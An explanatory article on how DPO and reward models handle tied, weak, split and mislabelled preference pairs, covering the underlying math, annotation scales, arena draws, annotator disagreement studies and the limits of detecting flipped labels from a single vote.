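# Tied, weak and flipped preference pairs in pairwise preference learning

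## What are clean, flipped and tied preference pairs?

Pairwise preference learning methods train a language model on comparisons between responses. A human or machine judge reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Training then makes the model more likely to produce responses like the chosen one. Developers use these methods late in training, once the model can follow instructions, because tone, clarity and the right amount of detail are easier to recognise in a comparison than to write down as a rule. Each comparison is recorded as a preference pair, consisting of the prompt, a response marked "chosen" and a response marked "rejected".

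Each preference pair has a label that marks one of two responses as better. In a clean pair, the label matches the real preference, and in a flipped pair, it reverses that preference. In a tied pair, neither response was better, but the label still marks one as the winner.

### One prompt, four comparisons

Suppose the prompt is "How long do I boil an egg for a soft yolk?" and one response, A, reads "Six minutes in boiling water, then a minute in cold water." Four invented rivals give four pairs:

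- The vague answer: "It depends on the egg, but somewhere between four and nine minutes." Nine judges in ten would pick A over it.
- The reworded answer: "Boil it for six minutes, then leave it in cold water for a minute." This is A in other words, and nobody has a reason to prefer either.
- The shorter answer: "Six minutes in boiling water." The cold water helps a little, so six judges in ten would pick A, without much conviction.
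- The long answer: three paragraphs on egg size, altitude and the temperature of the fridge. Half the judges want the short answer and half want the explanation, and nearly all of them are sure.

The preference probability, p, is the chance that a judge drawn from the intended population prefers the first response, here A. The intended population is the people whose preferences the developer hopes to serve, who may not be the people who label the pairs. For A, p is 0.9 against the vague answer, 0.5 against the reworded one, 0.6 against the shorter one and 0.5 against the long one.

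*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure, in which a model produces two responses to each prompt and human labellers state which one they prefer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most of the popular data sets for methods of this kind now come from a strong language model that rates the outputs of other models. In mathematics, a developer can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one. Some labelling screens offer a graded scale, with or without a tie in the middle, but developers commonly reduce the answer to a win or loss before training. Lambert also points out that "chosen" means better than the alternative shown, so both responses in a pair can be wrong.

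### From a comparison to a reward

To learn from such records, a developer needs an assumption about how preferences arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons of any sort. It gives every response a hidden score, its reward r, and sets

p = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂),

where σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the two rewards matters, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. A difference of zero gives p = 0.5, and a difference of 2.2 gives p = 0.9. The model has no outcome for a draw: two equal responses produce a coin toss between two possible winners.

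The older way to use this formula is to train a separate reward model. The developer takes a language model, adds a small layer that outputs a single number, the reward r, and trains the whole model to score chosen responses above rejected ones. Training minimizes a loss, which for each pair is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), with natural logarithms throughout. A second stage uses reinforcement learning to raise the reward of the language model's responses, with a penalty for drifting from a frozen copy of the starting model. The frozen copy is called the reference policy (a "policy" is a model regarded as a probability distribution over responses), and a constant β sets the weight of the penalty.

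Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, reaches the same goal without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: the policy that best trades reward against the penalty gives each response a probability proportional to ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β), where ref(y) is its probability under the reference policy. Solving this for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π(y)/ref(y)) + β log Z,

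where π(y) is the trained policy's probability and Z is a sum over all possible responses, which nobody can compute in practice. But Z depends only on the prompt. When one subtracts the reward of one response from that of another, it cancels, and what remains is the margin:

m = β [ log(π(chosen)/ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/ref(rejected)) ].

The margin m measures how far training has moved the policy towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one. If β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one, m is 0.1 × (log 2 + log 2), or about 0.14. The DPO loss, −log σ(m), is the reward-model loss with this margin in place of the reward difference.

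Each training step follows the gradient of that loss. For DPO, the step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a strength of β times σ(−m). The factor σ(−m) is 0.5 when the margin is zero, falls to 0.1 when the margin reaches 2.2, and rises to 0.9 when the margin is −2.2. Pairs that the model orders opposite to the recorded label therefore affect training much more than pairs it already orders as recorded.

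This is sensible as long as the records are right. Suppose the model has learned to favour A over the vague answer by 2.2, but a misclick has recorded the vague answer as chosen. The margin in favour of the recorded choice is then −2.2, so the flipped pair gets a push of 0.9, nine times what it would get if recorded correctly. The better the model has learned the true preference, the harder a flipped pair pushes the model away from it.

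### Where the margin should stop

Neither loss contains a target for the margin. One appears only when a comparison has many labels and some of them disagree. Take A against a single rival, measure m in favour of A, and imagine an unlimited number of honest labels. A share p of them cost −log σ(m) each and the remaining 1 − p cost −log σ(−m), so the average loss is

−p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m).

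The slope of the expected loss with respect to m is σ(m) − p. It is zero when σ(m) = p, so the best margin is the log-odds of the preference, m = log(p/(1 − p)). That is 0 at p = 0.5, 0.41 at p = 0.6, 0.85 at p = 0.7 and 2.20 at p = 0.9. When m is below the best margin, the labels for A push it up more than the labels against A push it down, and the reverse is true when m is above it. The same calculation holds for a reward model, with the reward difference in place of m.

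*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) states the result in terms of the policy. Perfect optimisation multiplies the reference model's ratio of the two responses' probabilities by (p/(1 − p))^(1/β). With β at 0.1, this factor is about 58 for a preference p of 0.6 and about 3.5 billion for a preference of 0.9. These factors are less extreme than they look, since the probability of a whole response is a product over all its tokens, but they show how strongly the optimised policy depends on whether a pair's preference is taken to be 0.6 or 0.9.

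For a tie the factor is 1, so the ideal policy keeps the reference model's probability ratio between the two responses, as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) show in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. A margin of zero therefore does not mean that the two responses are equally likely. If the reference model was five times as likely to write A as the reworded answer, the trained model should be too.

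The labels pull the margin towards the log-odds, but real training does not reach this ideal. On AlpacaFarm's validation data, the 2024 paper on preference rankings found that Zephyr-7B-DPO gave the majority's choice the higher probability in only 42% of pairs. Perfect optimisation would have produced 99% at the middle of the range of β that Chen and colleagues tried. Part of the shortfall comes from length, because long responses have low probabilities regardless of quality, but with a correction for length the figures were still 54% and 98%.

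### Exact definitions

"Tied", "weak" and "split" describe how strong the preference between two responses is in the population, while "clean" and "flipped" describe whether the record agrees with that preference. A weak preference can have a clean or a flipped record. A tied pair can have neither, because there is no true preference for the record to match or contradict, and swapping the two responses just produces another tied pair.

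| Kind of pair | Preference in the population | Recorded direction | Wanted effect on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | A true preference | Matches it | Raise it, as far as the log-odds |
| Flipped | A true preference | The reverse, through an error | Reverse it, so that it ends below zero |
| Tied | None, p = 0.5 | Arbitrary | Hold it near zero |
| Weak | A true preference, p only a little above 0.5 | Often against the majority, even without error | Stop at a modest value in favour of the better response (0.41 at p = 0.6) |
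| Split | Clear but opposite preferences in different judges | Depends on who judged | Stop at the log-odds of the overall share, if the aim is to serve the average judge |

"Ambiguous" covers any pair whose recorded direction carries little information because the pair is tied, weak, split or hard to judge.

The split pair, A and the long answer, has a p of 0.5, the same as A and its rewording, so the formula gives both pairs a margin of zero. But either choice in the split pair disappoints half the readers, while no reader is worse off with A or its rewording. Since p is the same in both cases, a developer who cares about the difference needs to know who the judges were.

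Researchers define these categories slightly differently. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026), a method that sorts pairs during training, defines three states by whether to reinforce the recorded direction, reverse it, or avoid pushing strongly either way. Its tie state is broader than p = 0.5. It includes pairs whose responses are similarly good or similarly bad, and pairs for which the current model's margin gives too little evidence of a direction. The second group depends on the state of the model, so a pair can leave it during training without any change in people's preferences. Chen and colleagues, in the paper on ties, built tied pairs for machine translation by taking, for each source sentence, the two different translations with the smallest gap in an automatic quality score. These pairs are close in quality, and some are surely weak preferences by the strict definition.

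### A minority label is not a flip

Suppose p is 0.7 for A against a fifth rival. On average, three out of ten judges will choose the rival. Their labels differ from the majority's but are not flipped, because these judges prefer the rival and did not misread the question or press the wrong button.

Honest minority labels keep the best margin at 0.85. If a developer "corrected" them all, the share of labels for A would rise from 0.7 to 1, and the best margin would become infinite. If errors instead reverse a random fifth of all labels, the share for A falls to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, and the best margin shrinks to 0.49. On a tied pair, random errors leave the share at one half whatever the flip rate, because they reverse as many labels for A as for B.

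Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, build this separation into their theory. They first draw an honest label from the Bradley-Terry model and then, for a flipped comparison, record the opposite label. Since the honest label is itself a random draw, it sometimes goes against the majority, and flipping it then produces a label that agrees with the majority. If A is preferred with probability p = 0.7, three in ten flipped labels favour A. They also give each comparison a reliability weight, which is 1 for a label that transmits the true preference, 0 for one that transmits its opposite, and 1/2 for a genuine tie, where the label carries no information.

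Researchers who study flipped pairs usually create them artificially. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026), for example, swaps the two responses in each training pair with a preset probability. A swap rate of 20% gives a flip rate of 20% only if every original pair was clean, because swapping a tied pair leaves it tied and swapping a flipped pair corrects it. The researchers had reason to doubt their original labels. When they assembled a small set of trusted pairs, they had three language models check the labels and reversed those that all three judged wrong.

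### What a single label leaves out

In most data sets each comparison carries one label. If we collect one honest label for each of the four egg comparisons, the chance that all four favour A is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5, about one in seven, so a file could plausibly contain four records with A as chosen. A fifth record might mark the vague answer as chosen over A by mistake. All five records have the same form, a chosen response and a rejected one, and the loss for each is −log σ(m).

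DPO training normally starts with the policy equal to the reference policy, so every margin is exactly zero. At the first step, all five pairs therefore get the same factor of 0.5, each in its recorded direction. In later steps, the loss for a pair with one label keeps falling as the margin grows, with no minimum at 0.41, 2.20 or any other finite margin. Chen and colleagues warn in their paper on rankings against reading one person's choice as a preference probability of 1. Only labels on other, similar pairs can counteract the push toward a larger margin, because the model uses the same parameters for all pairs. How well they do so depends on how many similar pairs there are and how similarly the network represents them.

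More judges per pair would help if the training file kept their individual votes. In 2024 Chen and colleagues found that the vast majority of data sets either used a single rater or released only the aggregated result. A majority vote removes many accidental flips, but it records the shorter answer, which four judges in ten preferred, the same way as the vague answer, which one in ten preferred. It also discards the minority votes that would have stopped the margin at 0.41.

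## What do annotators mean when they do not choose?

Annotators fail to choose between two responses for several reasons. The responses may be equally good, or one may be better by too little to notice. The annotator may lack a fact needed to decide. Each response may have its own strengths, with no common measure for comparing them. Or each annotator may have a clear preference but disagree with the others, so that only the group fails to pick a winner. A win-or-loss label records none of these five situations. A "tie" option records some of them but doesn't distinguish between them.

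### Telling the five reasons apart

The egg answer and its rewording are equal in quality. If someone adds a useful detail to one of them, such as an extra half minute for an egg straight from the fridge, judges will pick that one. Philosophers use this as a test for equality, often called the small-improvement test. The judge must first prefer the improved response to its earlier version, and then compares it with the other original response. If the judge prefers the improved response again, the original pair was tied. If not, the original two were not equal, and they may be incomparable.

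A judge might compare two responses to the prompt "What should I write to a friend whose father has died?" One is a warm letter about grief, and the other is a short note that offers to cook on Tuesday and drive the children to school. The judge may see merit in both and be unable to rank them. If a clumsy phrase in the letter is then corrected, the judge may prefer the new letter to the old one but still be unable to rank it against the note. If the judge had considered the original letter and the note exactly equal, the correction would have made the letter preferable to the note.

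Missing facts can produce the same result. Suppose a rival egg answer reads "Put the egg in cold water, bring it to the boil and take it out after three minutes." A judge who has never cooked an egg that way does not know whether the yolk will be soft. A small improvement to the other answer will not help the judge choose, because the yolk matters far more. The judge could find out by boiling an egg, but no such experiment would settle the choice between the letter and the note. So a judge should have the relevant facts before anyone concludes that two responses are incomparable.

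A difference too small to notice passes the test as if it were a tie. If one copy of the egg answer lacks its final full stop, most readers won't notice, and any visible improvement to either copy will decide their choice. Detecting such a small difference takes many votes. If 52% of judges favour the copy with the full stop, it takes about 2,500 votes for that share to be two standard errors above one half. This hardly matters for one pair, but when the same flaw recurs across thousands of pairs, the labels tend to favour the answers without it, and a model can learn that pattern.

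The test does not apply when people disagree with each other, because each judge of the short and long egg answers already has a preference. The lack of a winner appears only when someone adds up the votes.

### What different buttons record

Suppose judges use the buttons they have as the designers intended. The five reasons then leave different traces:

| Reason | Forced choice | "Tie" button | "Tie" and "can't tell" buttons | Votes from several judges |
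|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal quality | Arbitrary pick | Tie | Tie | Mostly ties, or an even vote that changes on repetition |
| Difference too small to notice | Nearly arbitrary pick | Tie | Tie | A slight lead, visible over many votes |
| Missing facts | Guess | Tie or guess | Can't tell | Guesses, unless some judges know the answer |
| Incomparable strengths | Arbitrary pick | Tie, for want of another button | Either button | Much like equal quality |
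| Disagreement between people | The judge's own preference | The judge's own preference | The judge's own preference | Steady votes on both sides |

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) let contractors mark two video clips as equally good or as impossible to compare. The clips were one to two seconds long, and the comparisons were used to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents. For ties, the researchers gave each clip a label of one half, which makes the loss smallest when the two predicted rewards are equal. They left incomparable pairs out of the database.

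The instructions told contractors to click "tie" if both clips looked about the same, and "can't tell" if they did not understand a clip or found it hard to evaluate. In a task where the robot had to keep a pendulum upright, the researchers expected many ties where the pendulum had fallen and many "can't tells" where it was off the side of the screen. So although the paper calls the dropped pairs incomparable, contractors mostly clicked "can't tell" because they lacked information. They had little reason to find the clips' strengths incomparable, because the instructions ranked the criteria. For a hopping robot, they were to judge movement to the right first and use height only to break ties. Guidelines for judging text can also rank the criteria, but then the label reflects that ranking, and a judge who would have weighed the criteria differently cannot show it.

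Developers of chat models have often removed the tie option and asked annotators how strong their preference is instead. To collect training data for *Llama 2* (2023), Meta had annotators pick one of two responses and then rate it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better/unsure". The last label does not distinguish a tiny difference from uncertainty about which response is better. Meta did allow ties when annotators later evaluated the finished models, using a seven-point scale with "About the same" in the middle.

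Meta also measured how often its reward models agreed with the annotators at each level. On helpfulness data, the helpfulness model matched 80.7% of choices marked "significantly better", 67.5% of those marked "better", 60.9% of those marked "slightly better" and 54.7% of those at the lowest level. On safety data, the safety model's agreement fell from 94.3% at the highest level to 55.3% at the lowest. Even a good model can score this low. If 55 out of 100 judges prefer a response, a model that always predicts the majority choice will match only 55% of individual labels. Agreement between human annotators also fell as the responses became more similar, which suggests that many labels at the bottom of the scale were close to random.

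*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a similar scale, with "marginally better" as the lowest level. Meta used only pairs from the top two levels for reward modeling and DPO, and discarded pairs with similar responses.

### When a tie comes from arithmetic

Annotators for Nvidia's HelpSteer data sets could not rate two responses as equal either. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) explain in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that they wanted to discourage noncommittal answers and make annotators look closely at small differences. Three to five people judged each pair on a scale from −3 (response 1 is much better) to 3 (response 2 is much better), with no zero. Annotators could also report that neither response was valid. For each pair, the researchers averaged the three most similar scores and rounded to the nearest whole number. They removed 10% of the tasks because even those three scores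 were more than two points apart.

Of the remaining pairs, 22% had an overall score of 0, and a further 33% had a slight preference one way or the other. No annotator had reported a tie, because the scale had no zero. On this scale, three scores within two points of each other can round to 0 only if two annotators slightly prefer one response and the third slightly prefers the other. Every "A = B" in this data set is therefore a split of this kind, apart from a small number of pairs with fewer than three usable scores. Some of these pairs are surely equal, and others are weak preferences with which one annotator sincerely disagreed. Wang and colleagues dropped them all from training as low-confidence.

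The same procedure can turn a split between annotators into a clear preference. Suppose five annotators give scores of −3, −2, −2, 2 and 3. The three most similar scores are the negative ones and their average rounds to −2, so the data set lists response 1 as better, with good agreement. The scores of the two annotators who firmly preferred response 2 are discarded as outliers. Removing outliers and widely spread scores raised the measured agreement between annotators from 0.489 to 0.843 (on weighted Cohen's κ, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Part of that gain comes from better data, and part comes simply from removing scores that disagreed.

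Comparisons reveal some preferences that separate ratings miss. The annotators also scored each response for helpfulness on a five-point scale. In 45.5% of the pairs with equal scores, their averaged comparisons still favored one response. A developer who treats equal ratings as ties would count many weak preferences as ties.

The share of hesitant answers also depends on how a project collects them. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used the same scale on more than 40,000 pairs. In the general, science and code parts, the scores cluster around "better" in each direction. In the multilingual part they cluster around zero, as in HelpSteer2-Preference. The researchers suggest that the annotation company Scale AI may have trained its staff to give firmer judgments, while a second company handled the multilingual part. But Scale AI also annotated HelpSteer2-Preference,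 where hesitant answers were common. The researchers also suggest that the multilingual prompts were easier because they came from ShareGPT, an older collection of user conversations. But the code prompts came from ShareGPT too, and their scores were firm. Perhaps both factors contributed. "Slightly better" in one data set need not mean the same p as "slightly better" in another.

### Draws in public arenas

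The largest collections of ties come from public websites called arenas, where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote. The site then updates each model's rating, much as in chess. A win moves points from the loser to the winner, and a draw pulls the two ratings closer together. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, asked whether a draw shows that two models are equally able. They used three data sets of 106,000, 24,000 and 30,000 votes, of which roughly 30 to 40% were draws.

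The study went through the votes in chronological order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. Skipping the updates for draws raised the share of correct predictions by a relative 0.5 to 3.0% on average, depending on the rating system, even though the test still included draws. Skipping the same number of votes at random brought no improvement. The gains are small, with a median relative gain of 1.2%, or roughly half a percentage point on an accuracy of about 47%. But if draws carried good information about the models, updating on them should have improved the predictions.

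The difficulty and subjectivity of a prompt predicted draws better than the models' ratings did. If someone asks for the capital of France, for example, a strong model and a weak one will both say Paris. GPT-4.1 scored the prompts in a sample of 3,000 votes from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. How close the two models' ratings were made almost no difference, except that draws were slightly rarer between the most unequal models.

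This result concerns models and does not carry over directly to preference pairs. The two answers that say Paris are equally good, even if one of the models that wrote them is much better than the other, so a label of one half would be right for that pair. It would be wrong to infer from this tie that the two models deserve equal ratings.

Some arenas also offer a "both are bad" button. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) reports 18.7% ties and 17.0% "both are bad" votes in its data. The total, 35.7%, is within the range of draws that Tang and colleagues found, perhaps because their single category of draws covers both buttons. The study treats a "both are bad" vote as a sign that neither answer met the voter's own threshold. One bad answer can still be clearly better than the other, and a voter with lower standards might have picked it. Turning these votes into tied pairs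 will therefore include some pairs where the voter had a preference but did not report it. Voters' standards can also change. The researchers tested whether changes in prompts, models and interface could explain a rise in these votes, and attribute the unexplained part to the judges.

### Why people disagree about the same pair

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained and released the individual votes for two data sets that had previously included only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four judges each, who could call one response slightly or significantly better or report a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five judges each, who scored both responses for helpfulness from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a one-point gap between the two scores as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

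One study called a pair "diverging" if judges disagreed about which response was better, excluding pairs on which every vote was a tie or a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. The group includes more than evenly split pairs, since a pair with one significant preference for A and one slight preference for B can qualify. In a narrower group, 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2, each response had at least one judge who significantly preferred it.

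To find the causes, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each data set and drew up ten categories. Three of them then labelled 50 further pairs from each, and agreed moderately well. A pair could have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%. These are the main ones:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
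| Formatting, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The samples are small, so differences of a few points mean little. Still, length is the most common cause in both, as with the short and long egg answers. A typical prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and the two responses had 356 and 53 words. In another case, a user asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, and the two responses did so in different but reasonable ways.

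Zhang and colleagues conclude that over 75% of the disagreements involve matters such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt, and that most come from individual preferences rather than annotator mistakes. The error category fits this account least well. If only some judges notice a mistake in a response, the others are missing information, and some of their votes may be flips in the strict sense. The researchers also had to infer the reasons for disagreement by reading the pairs. Because each judge voted only once, we don't know how many would have voted the same way a week later.

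### How reward models score a split pair

Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on each data set, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs. They trained some models on the majority label and others on every individual vote. They trained one type of model with the Bradley-Terry loss and, for HelpSteer2 only, another type to predict the helpfulness scores directly.

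The score-predicting model trained on combined labels gave an average gap of 1.57 points between two responses when judges agreed on a winner, and 0.86 points when most judges called a tie. The gap was 1.22 for diverging pairs and 1.34 for pairs with significant preferences on both sides, so the most divided pairs got a gap nearly as large as the pairs with an agreed winner. The Bradley-Terry models behaved similarly. On MultiPref, the one trained on majority labels gave its favoured response an average win probability of 0.79 for agreed preferences and 0.66 for agreed ties. This average always counts the response the model favours, so even random errors would push it above 0.5 on a tie. Training on every vote lowered these figures to 0.67 and 0.58, but the model still did not separate divided pairs from agreed ones.

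A second test shows this more directly. The researchers treated a small reward gap as a sign of disagreement and measured how often a divided pair had a smaller gap than a pair with an agreed winner. Guessing would score 0.5. All the standard reward models, including two much larger public ones, scored between 0.40 and 0.49, so they tended to give divided pairs slightly larger gaps than agreed ones. This may be because divided pairs often differ in length and format, which strongly affect reward models' scores.

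A model that learns the spread of opinion is better at detecting divided pairs. Zhang and colleagues trained one on the full set of votes, including ties and strengths, to predict a mean and a variance for each response's reward. It raised the detection score to 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, and it picked the preferred response about as accurately as the ordinary models. Another version, which predicted how many judges would give each helpfulness score, reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2. These improvements are modest. A detector at 0.648 still gets the order wrong in about a third of comparisons between a divided pair and an undivided one, so a developer could not rely on it alone to find the divided pairs in a dataset with one vote per pair.

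### Why an average makes a split look like indifference

For its experiments on MultiPref and three other data sets, *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) counts a tie as half a vote for each response and discards pairs in which each response gets exactly half the vote. It therefore discards a pair that four judges all call a tie, and also a pair on which two judges firmly prefer one response and two firmly prefer the other. This loses the information that no judge expressed a preference on the first pair, while all four did on the second.

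Keeping such a pair does not help if the model can learn only a single reward. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) gives the example of two annotators, one who likes iced coffee and one who likes hot. If their labels are pooled without names, comparisons of a cold coffee with a hot one split about 50:50. A reward model that assumes all the labels come from one annotator then fits neither person.

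Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly how much a forced choice without names conceals. In their model, a judge who looks at a pair may prefer A, prefer B or have no preference, and a judge with no preference tosses a fair coin. They describe each pair with three numbers:

- μ, the share who prefer A minus the share who prefer B.
- α, the share of answers with no preference behind them.
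- τ, the variance between judges in how they lean, which measures lasting disagreement.

The share of recorded labels for A is (1 + μ)/2. Neither α nor τ appears in this formula, so we cannot estimate them from these labels, however many we collect. They can take any values that satisfy α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

Suppose 70% of the labels favour A, so μ is 0.4. Perhaps 70% of judges firmly prefer A and 30% firmly prefer B, in which case α is 0 and τ is 0.84. Or perhaps 40% prefer A and the other 60% have no preference and choose at random, with half of them picking A. Then α is 0.6 and τ is 0.24. Both groups produce the same split of labels, but 30% of the first group would be unhappy with A, while nobody in the second would be.

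We can separate these cases by adding a "no preference" button, which measures α directly, and by asking the same judge twice, which measures τ. In both groups, two different judges disagree 42% of the time. When the same judge answers twice, the answers never conflict in the first group but conflict 30% of the time in the second, because judges who toss a coin toss it again for the second answer. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the rate of disagreement between judges minus the rate at which a judge conflicts with their own earlier answer always equals τ/2, which is 0.42 in the first group and 0.12 in the second.

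They tested the theory on simulated judges, with 512 ordinary labels per pair and between 2 and 64 extra answers of each type. With the ordinary labels alone, a rule for choosing between removing noise, personalising and asking for more information did little better than guessing. It became reliable in all three cases only when it had both repeated answers and responses from a "no preference" button. Real judges' answers will be harder to interpret. Someone who remembers their first answer may repeat it for consistency, and someone who always clicks the left response will seem to have a firm preference unless the second showing reverses the order. The "no preference" button also combines equality, incomparability and refusal to answer, so separating them would still require another button or something like the small-improvement test.

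### What groups of annotators can recover

If a data set records who gave each label, a developer can look for groups of people with similar preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes one such method, by Chidambaram and colleagues, which extends DPO with a standard technique called expectation-maximisation. Broadly, the technique starts with a guess about which hidden group each annotator belongs to and fits a separate policy to each group. It then revises the guess according to how well each policy predicts each person's labels, and repeats both steps. In the coffee example, success would mean one policy that favours iced coffee and one that favours hot, instead of a single policy that has learned nothing about temperature.

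Whether the groups can be found depends on the data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about the annotators, no estimator in a broad standard class can reliably recover how much people's reward differences vary, even from unlimited data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result that, with mixed annotators, the distribution of preferences cannot be worked out from finitely many pairwise comparisons alone, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary.

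Rankings can help distinguish divided judges from indifferent ones. Suppose half the judges rank iced coffee above lukewarm and lukewarm above hot, while the other half have the reverse order. Every pairwise comparison then splits 50:50, as it would if all the judges were indifferent. But only two of the six possible rankings occur, whereas indifferent judges would produce all six equally often. A ranking links several judgments by the same person, and separate anonymous comparisons lose that link.

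Publishing individual votes is therefore an easy first step. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends it and compares it to the way courts issue a majority ruling but keep dissenting opinions on file. It adds that individual votes still lose detail if they record only a win or a loss, and that scores for each response preserve more. HelpSteer2-Preference suggests a reason to collect both scores and comparisons, since its comparisons revealed preferences between responses with equal scores.

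### Ties and order effects in model judges

Ties need separate care when a language model does the judging, because it often picks a winner where most people see a tie. Zhang and colleagues gave their pairs to a model judge with a widely used prompt that allows ties. Where most people saw a tie, the judge still picked a winner in 42.6% of MultiPref pairs and 51.9% of HelpSteer2 pairs. It also picked a winner about as often when people had significant preferences on both sides as when they agreed on which response was better (76.0% and 73.1% on MultiPref, 65.0% and 64.6% on HelpSteer2). These were 2024 models, and newer judges may do better on real ties. But a stronger judge does not solve the problem of split pairs, because either choice goes against the preference of half the people.

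The judge also showed consistent preferences on divided pairs. When people disagreed about whether a model should comply with a request or refuse it, the judge favoured the response that complied in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. For unclear prompts, Zhang and colleagues had a judge score single responses out of ten. Those that covered several readings averaged 8.48, and those that asked the user for clarification averaged 6.94. A model trained on such labels learns a consistent preference on questions that divide the public, and the labels will not look noisy to the developer.

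The order of the two responses matters most when they are otherwise similar. In HelpSteer2-Preference, human annotators chose the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Slight preferences account for most of that difference (18.5% against 14.8%), and stronger preferences for only 1.4 points. The second response may also have come from better models more often, so order may not explain the whole difference. For comparison, Wang and colleagues cite 2023 measurements of position bias between 25% and 75% for GPT-4 and Claude as judges.

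Developers can run a model judge twice on each pair, swapping the order of the responses, and record a tie if the two results conflict. This catches pairs where the order decided the result, many of which will be equal or nearly equal. It misses the short and long egg answers, because a judge that consistently favors detail will pick the long one in both orders, and the pair will enter the training file as a clear preference.

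## Can one label tell a flip from a tie?

One label cannot tell a flip from a tie. A label on a tied pair can point either way, and so can a label on a pair with a strong preference, because some judges hold the minority view and others make mistakes. More labels on the same pair narrow the possibilities, but to separate errors from weak preferences, a developer also needs information about the judges or about similar pairs.

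### Several explanations for one vote

Suppose 100 judges compare A with a rival and 60 pick A. If nobody made a mistake, p is about 0.6, a weak preference. If errors reversed a third of the labels at random, p is about 0.8, because 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6. Write f for the flip rate and q for the share of recorded labels that favour A. Then q = (1 − f)p + f(1 − p), which rearranges to

2q − 1 = (1 − 2f)(2p − 1).

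For a 60:40 vote the left side is 0.2, and many combinations of p and f give that product:

| True preference p | Flip rate f | Best margin for the true preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0% | 0.41 |
| 0.7 | 25% | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1.39 |
| 0.9 | 37.5% | 2.20 |
| 1 | 40% | No upper limit |

A million votes would measure the product more precisely but would not rule out any row. A developer who assumes no errors will aim for a margin of 0.41, but the margin that matches the true preference may be 2.20.

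Labels on a tied pair split evenly whatever the flip rate. Labels on a pair with a strong preference also split evenly if the flip rate is one half. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes an annotator who sometimes considers a comparison carefully and otherwise picks at random. A random pick contradicts a real preference half the time, so an annotator who is careful with one comparison in three has a flip rate of one third. An annotator who is never careful has a flip rate of one half, so their labels split evenly for A against the vague egg answer, where p is 0.9, just as they do for A against its own rewording.

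### The limit for a single label

Luo and colleagues prove how well anyone could detect a flip from one label under generous conditions. Assume that the developer knows the pair's true margin d, which is the log-odds log(p/(1 − p)), and knows that the label is either honest or reversed, with equal probability. An honest label favours A with probability σ(d) and a reversed one with probability σ(−d). The best rule is to call a label honest if it agrees with the majority preference and flipped if it does not. This rule fails whenever the judge's own preference was the minority one, so its error rate is

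1/(1 + exp|d|).

That is 50% at d = 0, 27% at d = 1 and 5% at d = 3. It is 10% for A against the vague answer and 40% for A against the shorter one. No other rule does better. The distributions of honest and reversed labels converge as d approaches zero, so at d = 0 no rule can tell them apart.

Flip rates in practice are usually below one half. For a flip rate f, the same reasoning gives a smallest error of f or the minority share, whichever is lower. Suppose the flip rate is 10% and the vague answer is labeled better than A. A flip produces this label with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and an honest minority judge produces it with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the label is as likely to be honest as flipped. When the shorter answer is labeled better than A, these probabilities are 0.06 and 0.36, so six in seven such labels are honest. A developer who knew everything except which labels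 were flipped would therefore make the fewest mistakes by flagging none of them. Flips that agree with the majority are even harder to spot, because they look like ordinary correct labels.

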